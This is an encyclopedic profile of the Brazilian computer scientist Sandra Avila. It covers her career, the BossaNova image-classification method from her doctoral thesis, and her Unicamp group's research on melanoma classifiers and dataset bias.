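# Sandra Avila: career and research, from doctoral work on image recognition to the Unicamp Institute of Computing

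## Who is Sandra Avila, and what posts has she held?

Sandra Eliza Fontes de Avila is a Brazilian computer scientist. She works on machine learning, the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples, mostly for images and video. Since 2025 she has been an associate professor at the Institute of Computing of the University of Campinas (Unicamp), a public university in the state of São Paulo, where she also belongs to two AI research groups, recod.ai and H.IAAC. She usually signs as Sandra Avila, but some older papers use "de Avila", and Portuguese texts sometimes use "Ávila".

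Avila mainly studies image classifiers, programs that learn from labelled pictures to label new ones. To build one, researchers collect images labelled by people (as "melanoma" or "harmless mole", say), turn each image into a list of numbers, and fit a rule that predicts the labels from the numbers. They then test the rule on images not used in the fitting. The difficulty lies largely in turning images into useful numbers because, as Avila (2013) explained in her doctoral thesis, *Extended Bag-of-Words Formalism for Image Classification*, pixels have no meaning by themselves, unlike the words of a text. Until about 2012, researchers mostly designed this step by hand. Deep neural networks, which learn it from data too, then took over most of the field. Avila's thesis improved a hand-designed method, and most of her later projects use neural networks.

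Khipu's *Sandra Avila*, a short profile for a Latin American AI meeting, lists her areas of application as healthcare, sensitive media (such as pornography and violence) and precision agriculture. When the podcast Mundaréu (2023) recorded an episode with her and an anthropologist at the Institute of Computing, the hosts introduced her as a "computeira". This is her own word for the job, coined with the feminine ending that Portuguese gives to trades such as *cozinheira* (cook).

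### From Sergipe to Belo Horizonte

Avila earned her bachelor's degree in computer science in 2006 at the Federal University of Sergipe, in north-eastern Brazil. She then moved to Belo Horizonte for a master's at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG), which she finished in 2008 under Arnaldo de Albuquerque Araújo.

Her master's project was about video. Avila (2008), in *Uma Abordagem Baseada em Características de Cor para a Elaboração Automática*, built a program that boils a clip down to a few still frames: it describes frames by their colours, groups similar ones with a clustering algorithm, picks key frames from the groups and drops near-duplicates. Several dozen volunteers, all of whom she thanks by name, rated the summaries or made their own for comparison, and she reported better quality than the competing methods at a confidence level of 98%. (That figure is about how sure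 one can be of a difference, not about how big the difference was.)

She also had an early link to Paris through this project. Matthieu Cord, who later became her French doctoral supervisor, co-authored *VSUMM* (de Avila, da Luz and colleagues, 2008), a conference paper on the same kind of video summary.

### One thesis, two universities

Avila earned a joint doctorate, receiving degrees from both UFMG and Pierre and Marie Curie University (UPMC, or Paris 6) for a single thesis. UPMC has since become part of Sorbonne University, so her current CV has "Sorbonne Université" where older documents have UPMC or Paris 6.

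Brazil and France each have a record of Avila's thesis. The abstracts match almost word for word, but other details differ enough that a reader could take the records for two separate theses. The Brazilian copy is in English, is dated 14 June 2013, and lists Araújo as advisor and Cord as co-advisor. The French national register gives the title as *Extension du modèle par sac de mots visuels pour la classification d'images* (2013), the institution as Paris 6, and Cord as the only director. The thesis library of EURASIP, a European association for signal processing, lists the thesis once, under both universities and both supervisors.

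Avila thanks four supervisors in her acknowledgments: Araújo, Cord, Nicolas Thome and Eduardo Valle. The two records together leave out Thome and Valle. Thome worked with Cord at LIP6, the computer science laboratory of the Paris university. Valle was at neither of the universities that awarded the degree. *BOSSA*, a paper Avila wrote with Thome, Valle and others during her doctoral years, lists Valle at the RECOD laboratory at Unicamp, and Avila at both LIP6 and UFMG's image-processing laboratory, NPDI. So she was already working with someone at Unicamp well before she had a post there.

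Her funding also came from both Brazil and France. She was supported by a university cooperation programme between CAPES, the Brazilian federal agency for graduate education, and COFECUB, a French committee. Brazil's national research council (CNPq) and the research foundation of Minas Gerais (FAPEMIG) also supported her. She wrote that without the funding, the work "simply would not have happened". The work produced BossaNova, a way of describing images for a classifier.

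### Posts at Unicamp

Avila has worked at Unicamp ever since her doctorate. Her Unicamp page lists her as a postdoctoral researcher in the School of Electrical and Computer Engineering from 2013 to 2017. According to the biography at the end of Krishma Carreira's interview *Quais os limites éticos da inteligência artificial e como evitar vieses discriminatórios?*, the position came through an agreement with Samsung and a CAPES programme for postdocs, but it ended in 2016, and her professorship began in February 2017.

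Avila supervised students before she became a professor. In 2014 and 2015, she and Valle supervised work by three students of the engineering school, according to *Alumni*, Unicamp's list of her former students and postdocs. One of them studied a programming course for girls in secondary school, and Avila has continued to support teaching girls to program.

She became an assistant professor at the Institute of Computing in February 2017 and an associate professor in 2025, a post she still holds in 2026. Helena Maia, one of her former postdocs, is now a professor at the same institute.

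### RECOD and H.IAAC

RECOD (Reasoning for Complex Data), now called recod.ai, is a laboratory of the Institute of Computing coordinated by Anderson Rocha. Correio da Manhã's *Pesquisadores da Unicamp debatem IA e soberania digital com Lula e Alckmin* (2026) reports that it is considered one of the largest AI laboratories in Latin America, but gives no staff or budget figures to check this against. The article was prompted by a meeting on 11 August 2026 at which Rocha and Edson Borin, a colleague from the institute, discussed national AI policy with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The two argued that Brazil should build technology for its own needs instead of only consuming foreign systems.

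Avila is a faculty member of the laboratory but does not head it. Her work on images and video has carried the laboratory's name since her postdoc years. In 2014, for example, she was on a RECOD team that came second in an international contest to detect violent scenes in video.

H.IAAC, the Hub for Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Architectures, is younger and began with a narrower aim. A cognitive architecture is a design for a program that combines several mental functions, such as perception, memory and decision-making, in one system. The hub's founders drew up the project in 2020 to put such abilities into phones and tablets, so that the devices could make more decisions on their own and depend less on a person to start them. Unicamp's *Instituto de Computação inaugurates a pioneering laboratory for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that the hub had received R$20 million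 in all by the time it opened its own rooms in March 2023. Its backers were the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation, the software-promotion body Softex, the Eldorado Institute (a private research institute) and companies including Motorola. The Unicamp team had more than 50 people, including 23 professors.

Much of the money pays for people's time. Leandro Villas, who coordinated the project and directed the Institute of Computing, said the hub could pay scholarships well above the standard rate and would otherwise have lost its researchers to a job market that had heated up during the pandemic.

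The hub pays for a good part of Avila's group. Postdocs have worked with her on H.IAAC fellowships in "Natural language processing & cognitive architectures", and the hub also gives scholarships to several of her doctoral, master's and undergraduate students. Most research in natural language processing, the handling of human language by computer, centres on English. H.IAAC's *Natural Language Processing*, the outline of this research line, therefore lists building Portuguese datasets among the line's aims. The other lines in H.IAAC's *Research Areas* range from distributed learning to AI for finance and marketing.

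Avila broadly works on images at recod.ai and on language at H.IAAC, but the same people work on both. Carlos Caetano, a postdoc whose H.IAAC fellowship is for language processing, also supervises students with her on the recognition of child sexual abuse imagery.

Avila used to have a third affiliation, the High Performance Geophysics laboratory. *Sandra Avila*, a profile from her time as an assistant professor, published by the Unicamp computational science centre CCES, lists her in both that laboratory and RECOD. She supervised a few projects on seismic data around 2019 and 2020, and no longer lists the laboratory among her affiliations.

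### Teaching

Avila has mostly taught two courses. She taught Algorithms and Computer Programming, an introductory undergraduate course, in the first semester of every year from 2018 to 2024. She taught Machine Learning to undergraduates and graduate students together in the second semester of every year from 2017 to 2024. She also taught a graduate course on deep learning in 2019 and 2020, and an undergraduate course on information technology in 2024 and 2025.

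In the second semester of 2025 she taught a graduate course, Data Feminism. The term refers to the study of how data reflect differences in power, such as those between men and women, including who collects the data, who is missing from them and who gains from their use. In the first semester of 2026 she taught a workshop in basic computing, Oficina de Informática Básica I.

Avila had brought questions of this kind into her technical teaching earlier. In the interview with Carreira, she described an exercise from one of her courses in which one group of students had to define ethics and another had to find a news story about ethics, or the lack of it, in AI. She called the tasks very simple, but said the students began to question the problems they had chosen and the data they were using, and the final project changed direction. This is a teacher's account of one class, with no comparison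 group, so it is weak evidence that such exercises work in general. It does show that she wanted students to ask ethical questions while they could still change their projects.

Avila also does outreach outside the degree programmes. She told Carreira about Meninas SuperCientistas ("Super-Scientist Girls"), an event where women talk about their own research to girls in the sixth to ninth grades. Avila thinks a girl who sees what the speakers do may conclude that she could do it too, without being told that computing is for women.

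### Awards and grants

Avila's own main awards and grants come from Google and L'Oréal. Unicamp's *Awards & Achievements* lists the Google projects, and she has since added the L'Oréal prize to her Unicamp page.

| Year | Giver | Award | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google | Latin America Research Award | Improving Skin Cancer Classification with Generative Adversarial Networks |
| 2019 | Google | Latin America Research Award | Extension of the 2018 project |
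| 2020 | Google | Latin America Research Award | Rethinking Automated Skin Cancer Classification with Unsupervised Representation Learning (an extension) |
| 2021 | Google | Latin America Research Award | The Quest for Generalization in Small Medical Datasets |
| 2022 | Google | Award for Inclusion Research | Dark Skin Matters: Fair and Unbiased Skin Lesion Models |
| 2025 | L'Oréal Brasil | Inclusive Dermatology Award | Black Skin Matters: Artificial Intelligence Models for Analysis of Black Skin Lesions |

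The titles show a single line of research with a shifting emphasis. The first two projects used generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks that learn to produce artificial images, to improve skin-cancer classifiers. The 2020 project turned to learning from images without labels, and the 2021 one to whether a model trained on a small medical dataset still works on other data. From 2022 the focus is on which people the models work for. Avila told Carreira that the images available to researchers come essentially from white people.

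Each Latin America award went jointly to Avila and a student, and helped pay for the student's research. Google's programme had already given scholarships for 2016 and 2017 to Michel Fornaciali, a doctoral student whom Valle and Avila supervised, but Avila does not count those among her own awards.

In 2020 Avila represented Brazil in AI at the BRICS Young Scientist Forum, a meeting for researchers from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Unicamp has also given her its inventors' prize for a licensed technology that filters sensitive media in real time.

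Avila's list for 2023 also includes "Top 2% of most-cited researchers in the world", credited to Stanford University and the publisher Elsevier. This is a citation ranking with no applications or jury. Its compilers calculate a score for each scientist from citation data and publish those at the top. The ranking is decent evidence that other researchers cite her papers a lot, but poor evidence of anything more specific, since a paper can be cited as a standard point of comparison, a source of data or a target of criticism. Unicamp equated citations with influence in its 2023 article on H.IAAC, which described a Stanford list that included some of the hub's professors as one of the world's "most influential scientists".

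## What did her doctoral research on image recognition contribute?

Avila's thesis improved the bag-of-words model, which most of the best image classifiers then used. Her version, BossaNova, stores more information about each image. It beat the plain model in every published test and came close to the strongest competing method of the time, but deep neural networks soon replaced this family of methods.

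### The bag-of-words model

The idea comes from text search, where a program can often tell what a document is about by counting its words and ignoring their order. Images have no ready-made words, so the program has to make some. Avila, Thome and colleagues (2012), in *Pooling in image representation*, the main journal paper on BossaNova, built their bag-of-words baseline like this:

1. Describe small patches. The program lays a dense grid over the image and describes the patch at each point with SIFT, a standard list of 128 numbers about the directions in which brightness changes. (The team compressed these to 64.) A typical photo gave about 8,000 such descriptors.
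2. Find the codewords. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts a sample of one million descriptors into 4,096 groups. The centre of each group is a codeword. This happens once, before the program describes any image as a whole.
3. Assign each patch to a codeword, a step called coding. In the classical model each patch goes to its nearest codeword and no other ("hard assignment").
4. Pool. The program adds up the patches at each codeword, so every image becomes a list of 4,096 numbers.
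5. Classify. For each label, a support vector machine learns a boundary between the lists of images that have the label and the lists of those that don't.

Pooling discards the positions of the patches. This is partly an advantage, since a dog on the left of a photo should get the same label as a dog on the right. To keep the rough layout, the team also pooled separately over parts of the image. On most datasets they used eight overlapping regions, including the whole image, and joined the resulting lists.

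The model also doesn't record how well each patch matches its codeword, so a near-perfect match and a poor one both add 1 to the count. Different things in an image, such as a person and a car, can then add to many of the same counts, which makes them hard for the classifier to tell apart. Avila worked on pooling. She observed in her thesis that other researchers had mostly worked on the coding step, and that their lists of numbers kept getting longer.

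### What BossaNova adds

BossaNova replaces the single count with a histogram of distances. Around each codeword, the program marks out a few bands of distance, called bins, and counts the patches in each. (Distance here means how different two descriptors are, not how far apart the patches lie in the photo.)

In an invented example with hard assignment and two distance bins, "close" and "farther off", two images each have six patches near a certain codeword. All six are close matches in the first image and farther off in the second. The plain count is 6 for both images, so the classifier cannot use this codeword to distinguish them. It can with the histograms, which are (6, 0) for the first image and (0, 6) for the second.

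The histogram still leaves out direction. Six patches that all differ from the codeword in the same way get the same histogram as six that each differ in a different way, provided the distances match.

Avila and colleagues had introduced the histogram in 2011 in a simpler method, BOSSA (Bag Of Statistical Sampling Analysis). They rescaled each histogram so that its entries added up to 1. This removed the information about how common the codeword was, so they added the count as an extra number. BossaNova kept this count and changed three other things.

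The first change was soft assignment. Under hard assignment, a patch almost midway between two codewords can switch from one to the other after a tiny change in the image. BossaNova instead splits each patch among its few nearest codewords (ten in some of the tests). The share of patch $x$ that goes to codeword $c_m$ is

$$\alpha_m = \frac{\exp(-\beta_m\, d(x, c_m))}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(-\beta_k\, d(x, c_k))}$$

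where $d$ is the distance, the sum runs over the $K$ nearest codewords, and $\beta_m = 1/\sigma_m^2$, with $\sigma_m$ measuring how spread out the codeword's cluster is. The histogram then adds up shares of patches instead of whole patches.

The second was a two-step normalisation. With thousands of codewords, most entries in the list are zero, which makes comparisons between lists unreliable. The program therefore takes the square root of each entry, which shrinks the large ones most, and then rescales the list to a standard length.

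The third was a weight $s$ on the plain counts, which BOSSA had simply placed next to the histograms. The team chose $s$ by trying values on held-out data, and ended up with 0.001 in the main tests. The full description of a region is

$$z = \big[\,[z_{m,b}],\; s\,t_m\,\big], \qquad m = 1,\dots,M, \quad b = 1,\dots,B$$

where $z_{m,b}$ is bin $b$ of the histogram for codeword $m$, and $t_m$ is the plain count. That makes $M \times (B+1)$ numbers. With 4,096 codewords and 2 bins, it comes to 12,288 per region.

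The main competing method, Fisher vectors, needed 32,768 numbers to describe an image. A Fisher vector records how the patches in an image deviate from each of a set of typical clusters, in both average and spread, along every dimension of the descriptor. With 256 clusters and 64 dimensions, this takes 2 × 256 × 64 numbers.

The shorter list did not reduce the overall computation BossaNova required. Fisher vectors work well with a linear classifier, which is fast to train. BossaNova needed a non-linear one to perform best, and Avila and colleagues acknowledged that this became intractable for collections of more than a million images. They hoped linear approximations would solve the problem but left testing them to future work.

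### How well it did

The team tested the methods on four public collections of labelled photos, using the same SIFT descriptors throughout. The scores below are mean average precision, except for 15-Scenes, where they are accuracy. Average precision measures how near the top the correct images appear when all test images are ranked by the classifier's confidence that a label applies. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all labels.

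| Dataset | Images | Labels | Bag-of-words | BOSSA | BossaNova | Fisher vectors | BossaNova + Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRFLICKR | 25,000 | 38 | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.4% | 54.3% | 56.0% |
| ImageCLEF 2011 | 18,000 | 99 | 31.2% | 32.9% | 35.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 9,963 | 20 | 53.2% | 54.4% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 61.6% |
| 15-Scenes | 4,485 | 15 | 81.1% | 82.9% | 85.3% | 88.1% | 88.9% |

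BossaNova clearly outperformed bag-of-words. Fisher vectors outperformed BossaNova on three of the four datasets, and the difference on the fourth, MIRFLICKR, was not statistically significant. Avila wrote in the conclusion of her results chapter that BossaNova was "tied with Fisher Vector", which is fair for MIRFLICKR but generous for the four datasets together.

The team called the 15-Scenes result peculiar and pointed to one category, industrial scenes, that lowered the average. The category scores in the thesis don't really support this. Fisher vectors scored higher in 14 of the 15 categories and tied in the other, suburbs, where both methods got everything right. Without industrial scenes, the gap would shrink only from about 2.8 points to about 2.4.

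Combining BossaNova with Fisher vectors gave the more impressive result, beating each method alone on all four datasets. Avila and colleagues had predicted this from how each method handles the shape of a cluster of patches. Fisher vectors treat each cluster as a single bell-shaped cloud. If an image's patches form two clumps within the cluster, their average can fall in the empty space between them and represent neither. BossaNova doesn't assume this shape, but it records less detail when the assumption holds. The combination needs 45,056 numbers per region, more than Fisher vectors alone.

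The histogram, the main idea of the thesis, probably accounted for less than half of BossaNova's improvement over bag-of-words. BOSSA already had the histogram, and it led bag-of-words by 1.2 to 1.8 points. The step from BOSSA to BossaNova added another 1.7 to 4.1 points and was the larger gain on every dataset. In the team's analysis of that second step on PASCAL VOC, soft assignment accounted for almost 48% of the variation, normalisation for about 31%, and weighting by itself for only 3%. Soft assignment and normalisation were both adapted from other groups' techniques. The bag-of-words baseline used hard assignment, so part of BossaNova's lead over it probably had little to do with distances.

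A control experiment on MIRFLICKR provides better evidence for the histogram. BossaNova's lists were three times as long as the baseline's, so the team tested whether length alone explained its higher score. They split each bag-of-words cluster into three smaller ones, which made the lists exactly as long as BossaNova's. This version scored 51.4%, no better than the ordinary baseline and 3 points below BossaNova, so extra length by itself apparently did not help much.

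The team also entered an outside contest, scored by its organisers, to label Flickr photos with 94 concepts ranging from rainbows to "melancholic". *BossaNova at ImageCLEF 2012 Flickr Photo Annotation Task* reports that BossaNova combined with Fisher vectors came second among the 28 submissions that used only the images, with 34.37%. BossaNova alone came third, with 33.64%. The winner was 0.44 points ahead of the combination, but Avila found that the difference was not significant. The winning team had chosen from 24 kinds of visual feature, whereas both BossaNova entries used only SIFT. I think this is the strongest single result in the thesis.

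### Detecting pornography

Avila also wanted to try the method on a practical problem, detecting pornography. Existing filters mostly relied on detecting bare skin, so they often flagged beach and sports scenes by mistake. The team collected 800 videos, totaling nearly 80 hours. Half were pornographic videos from sites that host nothing else, and they showed actors of many ethnicities. The other half came from a general video site. The team selected 200 of these at random and found the other 200 through searches such as "wrestling" and "swimming", which were chosen to produce difficult cases.

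The program cut each video into shots (about 20 on average), classified the middle frame of each shot, and labelled the video by a vote over those classifications. The descriptors included colour this time, and the team used fewer codewords (256) but more bins (10). Bag-of-words labelled 83.0% of the videos correctly, BOSSA 87.1% and BossaNova 89.5%. On 800 videos, bag-of-words would make about 136 mistakes and BossaNova about 84. The journal paper gives no Fisher vector result for this task.

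BossaNova still wrongly flagged videos of beaches, breastfeeding and children being bathed. It missed some pornographic videos that were of very poor quality or had little explicit content. Voting contributed to the errors because, when only one or two shots in a video are explicit, the other frames can outvote them even if the classifier labels every frame correctly.

The 89.5% is also not a reliable estimate of a working filter's accuracy, because half of the test videos were pornographic. A filter in a school or an office would normally handle a much smaller share, so false alarms would make up more of what it flagged. However, the team had deliberately made half of the harmless videos difficult.

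### Overtaken by deep networks

In her thesis abstract, Avila wrote that BossaNova "has the potential to become a new standard representation". This was a reasonable hope if its only competitors were other ways of summarising SIFT descriptors, but neural networks already made it doubtful.

Avila did discuss them briefly when her literature review covered alternative approaches. She wrote that their drawbacks were a huge number of values to learn and a hard optimisation problem, but that they had recently had much success on tasks with very large training sets. She did not include one in her experiments.

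She cited Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, for that success. Their network won that year's ImageNet contest, which had 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images. The runner-up, at 26.2%, used Fisher vectors, which had matched or beaten BossaNova on all four of the team's datasets.

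There is no direct comparison because nobody entered BossaNova in that contest. Even combined with Fisher vectors, it improved on Fisher vectors alone by only 0.8 to 2.1 points on the team's own benchmarks (by different measures), so it probably could not have closed a gap of almost 11 points. Its usual classifier also became impractical at around a million images. ImageNet had more than that, while Avila's largest dataset had 25,000.

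BossaNova did not become a standard. The thesis improved pooling, one hand-designed step in a system whose other steps were mostly hand-designed too, and neural networks outperformed such systems by learning nearly all the steps together. Avila still used the older approach in some later work, including her first work on melanoma.

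## What has she studied at Unicamp, and with which colleagues and students?

Avila's longest-running subject at Unicamp is skin lesion analysis, which uses image classifiers to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks. Her group began with BossaNova, the method from her thesis, and soon moved to deep networks. It then studied what information the networks used from the images, and found that they could often tell malignant cases from harmless ones even when the lesion was hidden.

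### From BossaNova to deep learning, with Eduardo Valle

Eduardo Valle, a co-author of the BossaNova papers, was her main partner in this work. They supervised two doctoral and three master's theses together, according to Unicamp's list of her former students.

They kept working on hand-designed methods for a while. Penatti, Avila and colleagues (2015), in *Semantic Diversity versus Visual Diversity in Visual Dictionaries*, asked whether a program needs codewords from every kind of image it will later label. They built codewords from 18 samples of one photo collection and found that samples with few labels worked about as well as samples with many. The test was less demanding than it sounds, since photos of dogs also show people and sofas, and every sample contained at least 11 of the collection's 20 labels. The team expected codewords to remain prominent for some years.

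Valle and Avila supervised both of Michel Fornaciali's theses. In his master's thesis (2015), he argued for "enhanced mid-level features", meaning methods like BossaNova. By the time of his doctoral thesis, *Reliable automated melanoma screening for the real world* (2019), the group had been relying on deep networks for three years.

The turning point was *Towards Automated Melanoma Screening* (Fornaciali, Carvalho and colleagues, 2016), which compared three programs on images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a collection for training doctors to examine skin with a magnifier called a dermoscope. The main comparison used 1,052 images, 267 of them melanomas. The team scored each program by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen melanoma as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Guessing gives 50%. An older bag-of-words method reached 81.2%, BossaNova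 84.6% and a deep network 89.3%.

A thousand images are far too few to train a deep network from scratch, so the team used transfer learning. They took a network already trained to sort everyday photos, ran the skin images through it without retraining it, and collected the 4,096 numbers from one of its last layers. They then trained a simple classifier on those numbers. Micael Carvalho, another student of Valle and Avila, had written his master's thesis on such methods, *Esquemas de transferência para aprendizado profundo em classificação de imagens* (2015). An experiment took minutes with the deep network and many days with either of the other two methods. Fornaciali and colleagues concluded that if anything could beat deep networks, it would be "a model from the future, not from the past".

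On the hardest images, those the Atlas rates as difficult for doctors, the deep network scored 50.0% and the two older methods scored about 58%.

The team also worried about how far such scores, including their own, could be trusted. They had chosen the older method because its authors described it better than most and reported 91.1%, but after more than a year of trying they could not get near that figure. In the group's first melanoma paper, in 2014, BossaNova had scored 93.7% on 747 images, nine points more than in 2016. The data and settings differed, so no single cause explains the drop, but it suggests how much a score can depend on the images. In the 2016 paper, the team called any machine learning result from fewer than a thousand samples "suspicious, to say the least", because models quickly learn the biases of small datasets.

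In that paper, Fornaciali and colleagues argued against first cutting out the lesion and analysing only that part, as most earlier programs did. Both of their methods skipped this step and still beat the older method, which used it, but they did not test any one method with and without it. Their advice looks different in hindsight because a program that receives the whole image can also use whatever surrounds the lesion.

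### Classifiers that never saw the lesion

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tested how much the surroundings gave away. Alceu Bissoto was then a master's student of Avila's, and Valle was again a co-author. The team used 2,594 images from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) and 872 from the Atlas. They made four versions of every image:

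1. The whole image.
2. The same image with the lesion blacked out, which leaves its outline and the skin around it.
3. A black rectangle over the lesion, which hides the outline too.
4. A larger rectangle, at least 250 by 250 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, which normally hides about 70% of the image. Its purpose was to hide the lesion's size.

They trained and tested a separate network on each version, repeating every experiment ten times. For the ISIC column below, they trained and tested the networks on different parts of the ISIC set. For the Atlas column, they trained the networks on ISIC images and tested them on the Atlas.

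| Version | ISIC (AUC) | Atlas (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Lesion blacked out | 77.3% | 72.3% |
| Rectangle over lesion | 77.1% | 71.3% |
| Larger rectangle | 71.1% | 71.5% |

The networks still scored about 71% with the lesion and most of the image hidden. Bissoto and colleagues called this "shocking" and blamed dataset bias, meaning regularities in the training data that help a model score well but don't hold where people will use it. For example, if clinics photograph suspicious lesions with a ruler more often than ordinary moles, a network can score well by detecting rulers.

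They pointed out that 71% was above the 67% that 157 German dermatologists had averaged in an earlier study. The comparison is loose, because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images through an online questionnaire and, unlike the networks, hadn't trained on thousands of labelled images from the same source. The gap between 71% and 50% is much better evidence. As a check, the team also trained a network on completely black images. It scored exactly 50%, which made it unlikely that an error in the test was leaking the answers.

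Some medical information may have remained in the images, although the team thought they had removed it all. The larger rectangle still grew when a lesion was too big for it, so the network could detect that some lesions were very large, and melanomas tend to be larger than harmless lesions. The skin at the edges might also hold some legitimate clues. The Atlas scores are therefore ambiguous. Bissoto and colleagues took them as a sign that the two collections share a bias, but real medical information would also carry over from one collection to the other. Dataset bias is still the likelier explanation for most of the effect, because doctors using their own checklists would have had almost nothing to assess in these images.

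The second half of the study added information instead of removing it. For the ISIC images, experts had marked five structures that dermatologists look for, such as streaks and globules. The team gave the networks these markings alone, then the marked regions in colour, and finally the whole image with the markings as an extra layer. None of these did better than the plain image, and the first two did worse than images of healthy skin with the lesion covered. The team suspected that the dataset had destroyed useful connections between the structures and the diagnosis. This half is less convincing because the ISIC markings were fairly coarse, as the team acknowledged, and a network given the whole image may already have found the structures by itself.

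The regional news site F3 Notícias reported the 86% score and Bissoto's caution that it came from a public set of images with known diagnoses, not necessarily from a real situation.

### Trying to remove the bias

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) next set out to find and remove the sources of bias. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, they went through all 3,466 images by hand and recorded seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, the edges of the gel used in the examination, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and patches stuck to the skin.

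None of the seven artefacts was strongly linked to the diagnosis. The networks might have combined several weak clues, but the team thought they were more likely to have used subtler ones, such as small differences in equipment that machines can detect but people can't see. The networks could detect the artefacts. When trained to do so on ISIC images, they scored between 85% and 98%, depending on the artefact, and at least 71% even with nine tenths of the image covered.

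An ordinary test can't show whether debiasing works, because the shortcuts a model uses also raise its test score. The team therefore built "trap sets", in which the artefacts go with one diagnosis in the training images and the opposite one in the test images. For example, if rulers mostly appear next to melanomas in training and next to harmless moles in the test, a model that has learned to associate rulers with melanoma will do badly on the test and may even score below 50%.

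They tried two remedies. The simpler one erased the background by replacing every pixel outside the lesion with the average of the training images at that point. The other was Learning Not to Learn (LNTL), a method that another group published in 2019. It splits the network into a front part, which turns the image into features, and several small classifiers that use those features. One classifier predicts the diagnosis, and seven others are each trained to detect one artefact. The artefact classifiers learn in the normal way, but the front part receives their corrections in reverse. It should gradually stop passing on information about rulers and hair while keeping the information needed for the diagnosis.

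All the networks in the table below learned from the biased training images. ResNet18, ResNet152 and Inceptionv4 are standard network designs.

| Network and remedy | Trap test (AUC) | Atlas, dermoscope images | Atlas, ordinary close-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, none | 44.7% | 72.2% | 65.8% |
| ResNet18, background erased | 62.4% | 70.5% | not tested |
| ResNet18, LNTL | 51.4% | 76.0% | 68.2% |
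| Inceptionv4, none | 52.6% | 78.5% | 63.4% |
| Inceptionv4, background erased | 55.8% | 72.4% | not tested |
| ResNet152, LNTL | 54.5% | 78.4% | 70.1% |

Only the ResNet18 rows compare both remedies on the same network. LNTL raised all three scores there, but its score on the trap test rose only from below chance to roughly chance. Erasing the background helped much more on the trap test but slightly hurt performance on the Atlas, and it can't remove hair or bubbles on top of the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that debiasing methods were not ready for this problem, which seems right, although they slightly understated LNTL's benefit by writing that it had helped only with the close-ups. They also listed what had failed, including training on a much larger set of 25,331 images.

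The erased backgrounds also help show what the 2019 networks had been using. With the larger rectangle in place and the remaining skin replaced by the average, images should differ in little except the rectangle's position and, for the biggest lesions, its size. The ISIC score fell from 71.1% to 59.8%, so slightly more than half of the advantage over guessing seems to have come from the visible edges of the image, and the rest from the rectangle.

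Neither study involved patients in a clinic, measured how many melanomas a biased classifier would miss in practice, or tested whether a doctor using one would notice its mistakes. The team also did not compare results by skin tone, sex or age, so the studies don't show whether some groups would fare worse than others. A trap test measures how much a model depends on artefacts, using images arranged in a way not found in any real clinic.

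Bissoto continued the work in a doctoral thesis under Avila and Valle, completed in 2024. *Avaliação e mitigação de vieses em análise de lesões de pele* reports that models which commonly scored above 90% in ordinary tests fell to 58% on trap sets. A training method that used the artefact labels to steer models towards more relevant features raised this to 68%. Erasing the background of the test images gave 72%, so the group had partly returned to the step it had argued against in 2016. The best result, 75%, needed a person to mark which points in an image mattered, so it was not fully automatic.

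### Skin tone, sex and age

Since the two bias studies, research has focused more on the patients for whom the models fail. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network on HAM10000, a widely used image set from Austria and Australia in which lighter skin outnumbers darker skin by about 20 to 1. They then tested the networks on 167 images from Bogotá. All five had lower precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of cancers found) for malignant lesions in people with darker skin.

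Low precision means that more of the flagged lesions are false alarms, and precision also falls when a group has fewer cancers. The paper instead explains the lower precision as a tendency to mistake cancers for harmless lesions, which is low recall. The size of the gap is also uncertain because there are so few images. The study does provide a test set with a recorded skin type for each patient, which Avila's group lacked in 2019 and 2020.

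Such records are rare, so researchers often estimate skin colour from the image itself. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) tested several methods on artificial images and found that estimates from small patches of skin shifted substantially with the lighting. Measured bias also depends on how skin tones are grouped. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) compared the share of cancers found across skin tones. The average gap was 20.9 percentage points with three groups and 28.6 with six. Some of the increase may be noise, since smaller groups give more erratic scores and the datasets have few images of dark skin. They proposed treating skin tone as a continuous scale instead.

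A gap between populations may also come mostly from differences in which diseases the image collections contain, rather than from skin colour. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) tries to separate the two explanations using three dermatology models and one general-purpose model.

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, cite the 2020 study and come closest to its method. They built training sets with controlled proportions of each sex and age group. Performance gaps between the sexes came mainly from unbalanced data, but the models did best on younger patients whatever the mix, so collecting balanced data would probably not be enough. They also tried a training method that, like LNTL, discourages the network from carrying unwanted information, in this case the patient's sex or age. It narrowed or closed the gap between the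 sexes when the training data were balanced or mostly female, but barely helped when they were mostly male.

Avila's group has also studied skin tone. Luana Felipe de Barros wrote her final undergraduate project in 2022 on how deep networks handle lesions on Black skin. Eduarda Gavião has been working on the same problem with methods that learn from unlabelled images. Her supervisors are Avila and Bissoto, Avila's former student.

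### Students and other projects

Unicamp's list of Avila's former students and postdocs, whose latest entry is from May 2026, contains 5 doctorates, 20 master's degrees, 17 undergraduate projects and 3 postdocs. These 45 entries cover 41 people, since four appear twice. Avila co-supervised all five doctorates and 15 of the master's theses, often with someone from another field. Paula Horta, for example, co-supervised a master's thesis in nutrition and health at UFMG on automatically monitoring food advertising. Other students have worked on mites in citrus crops, gender bias in court decisions and disturbing cartoons aimed at children.

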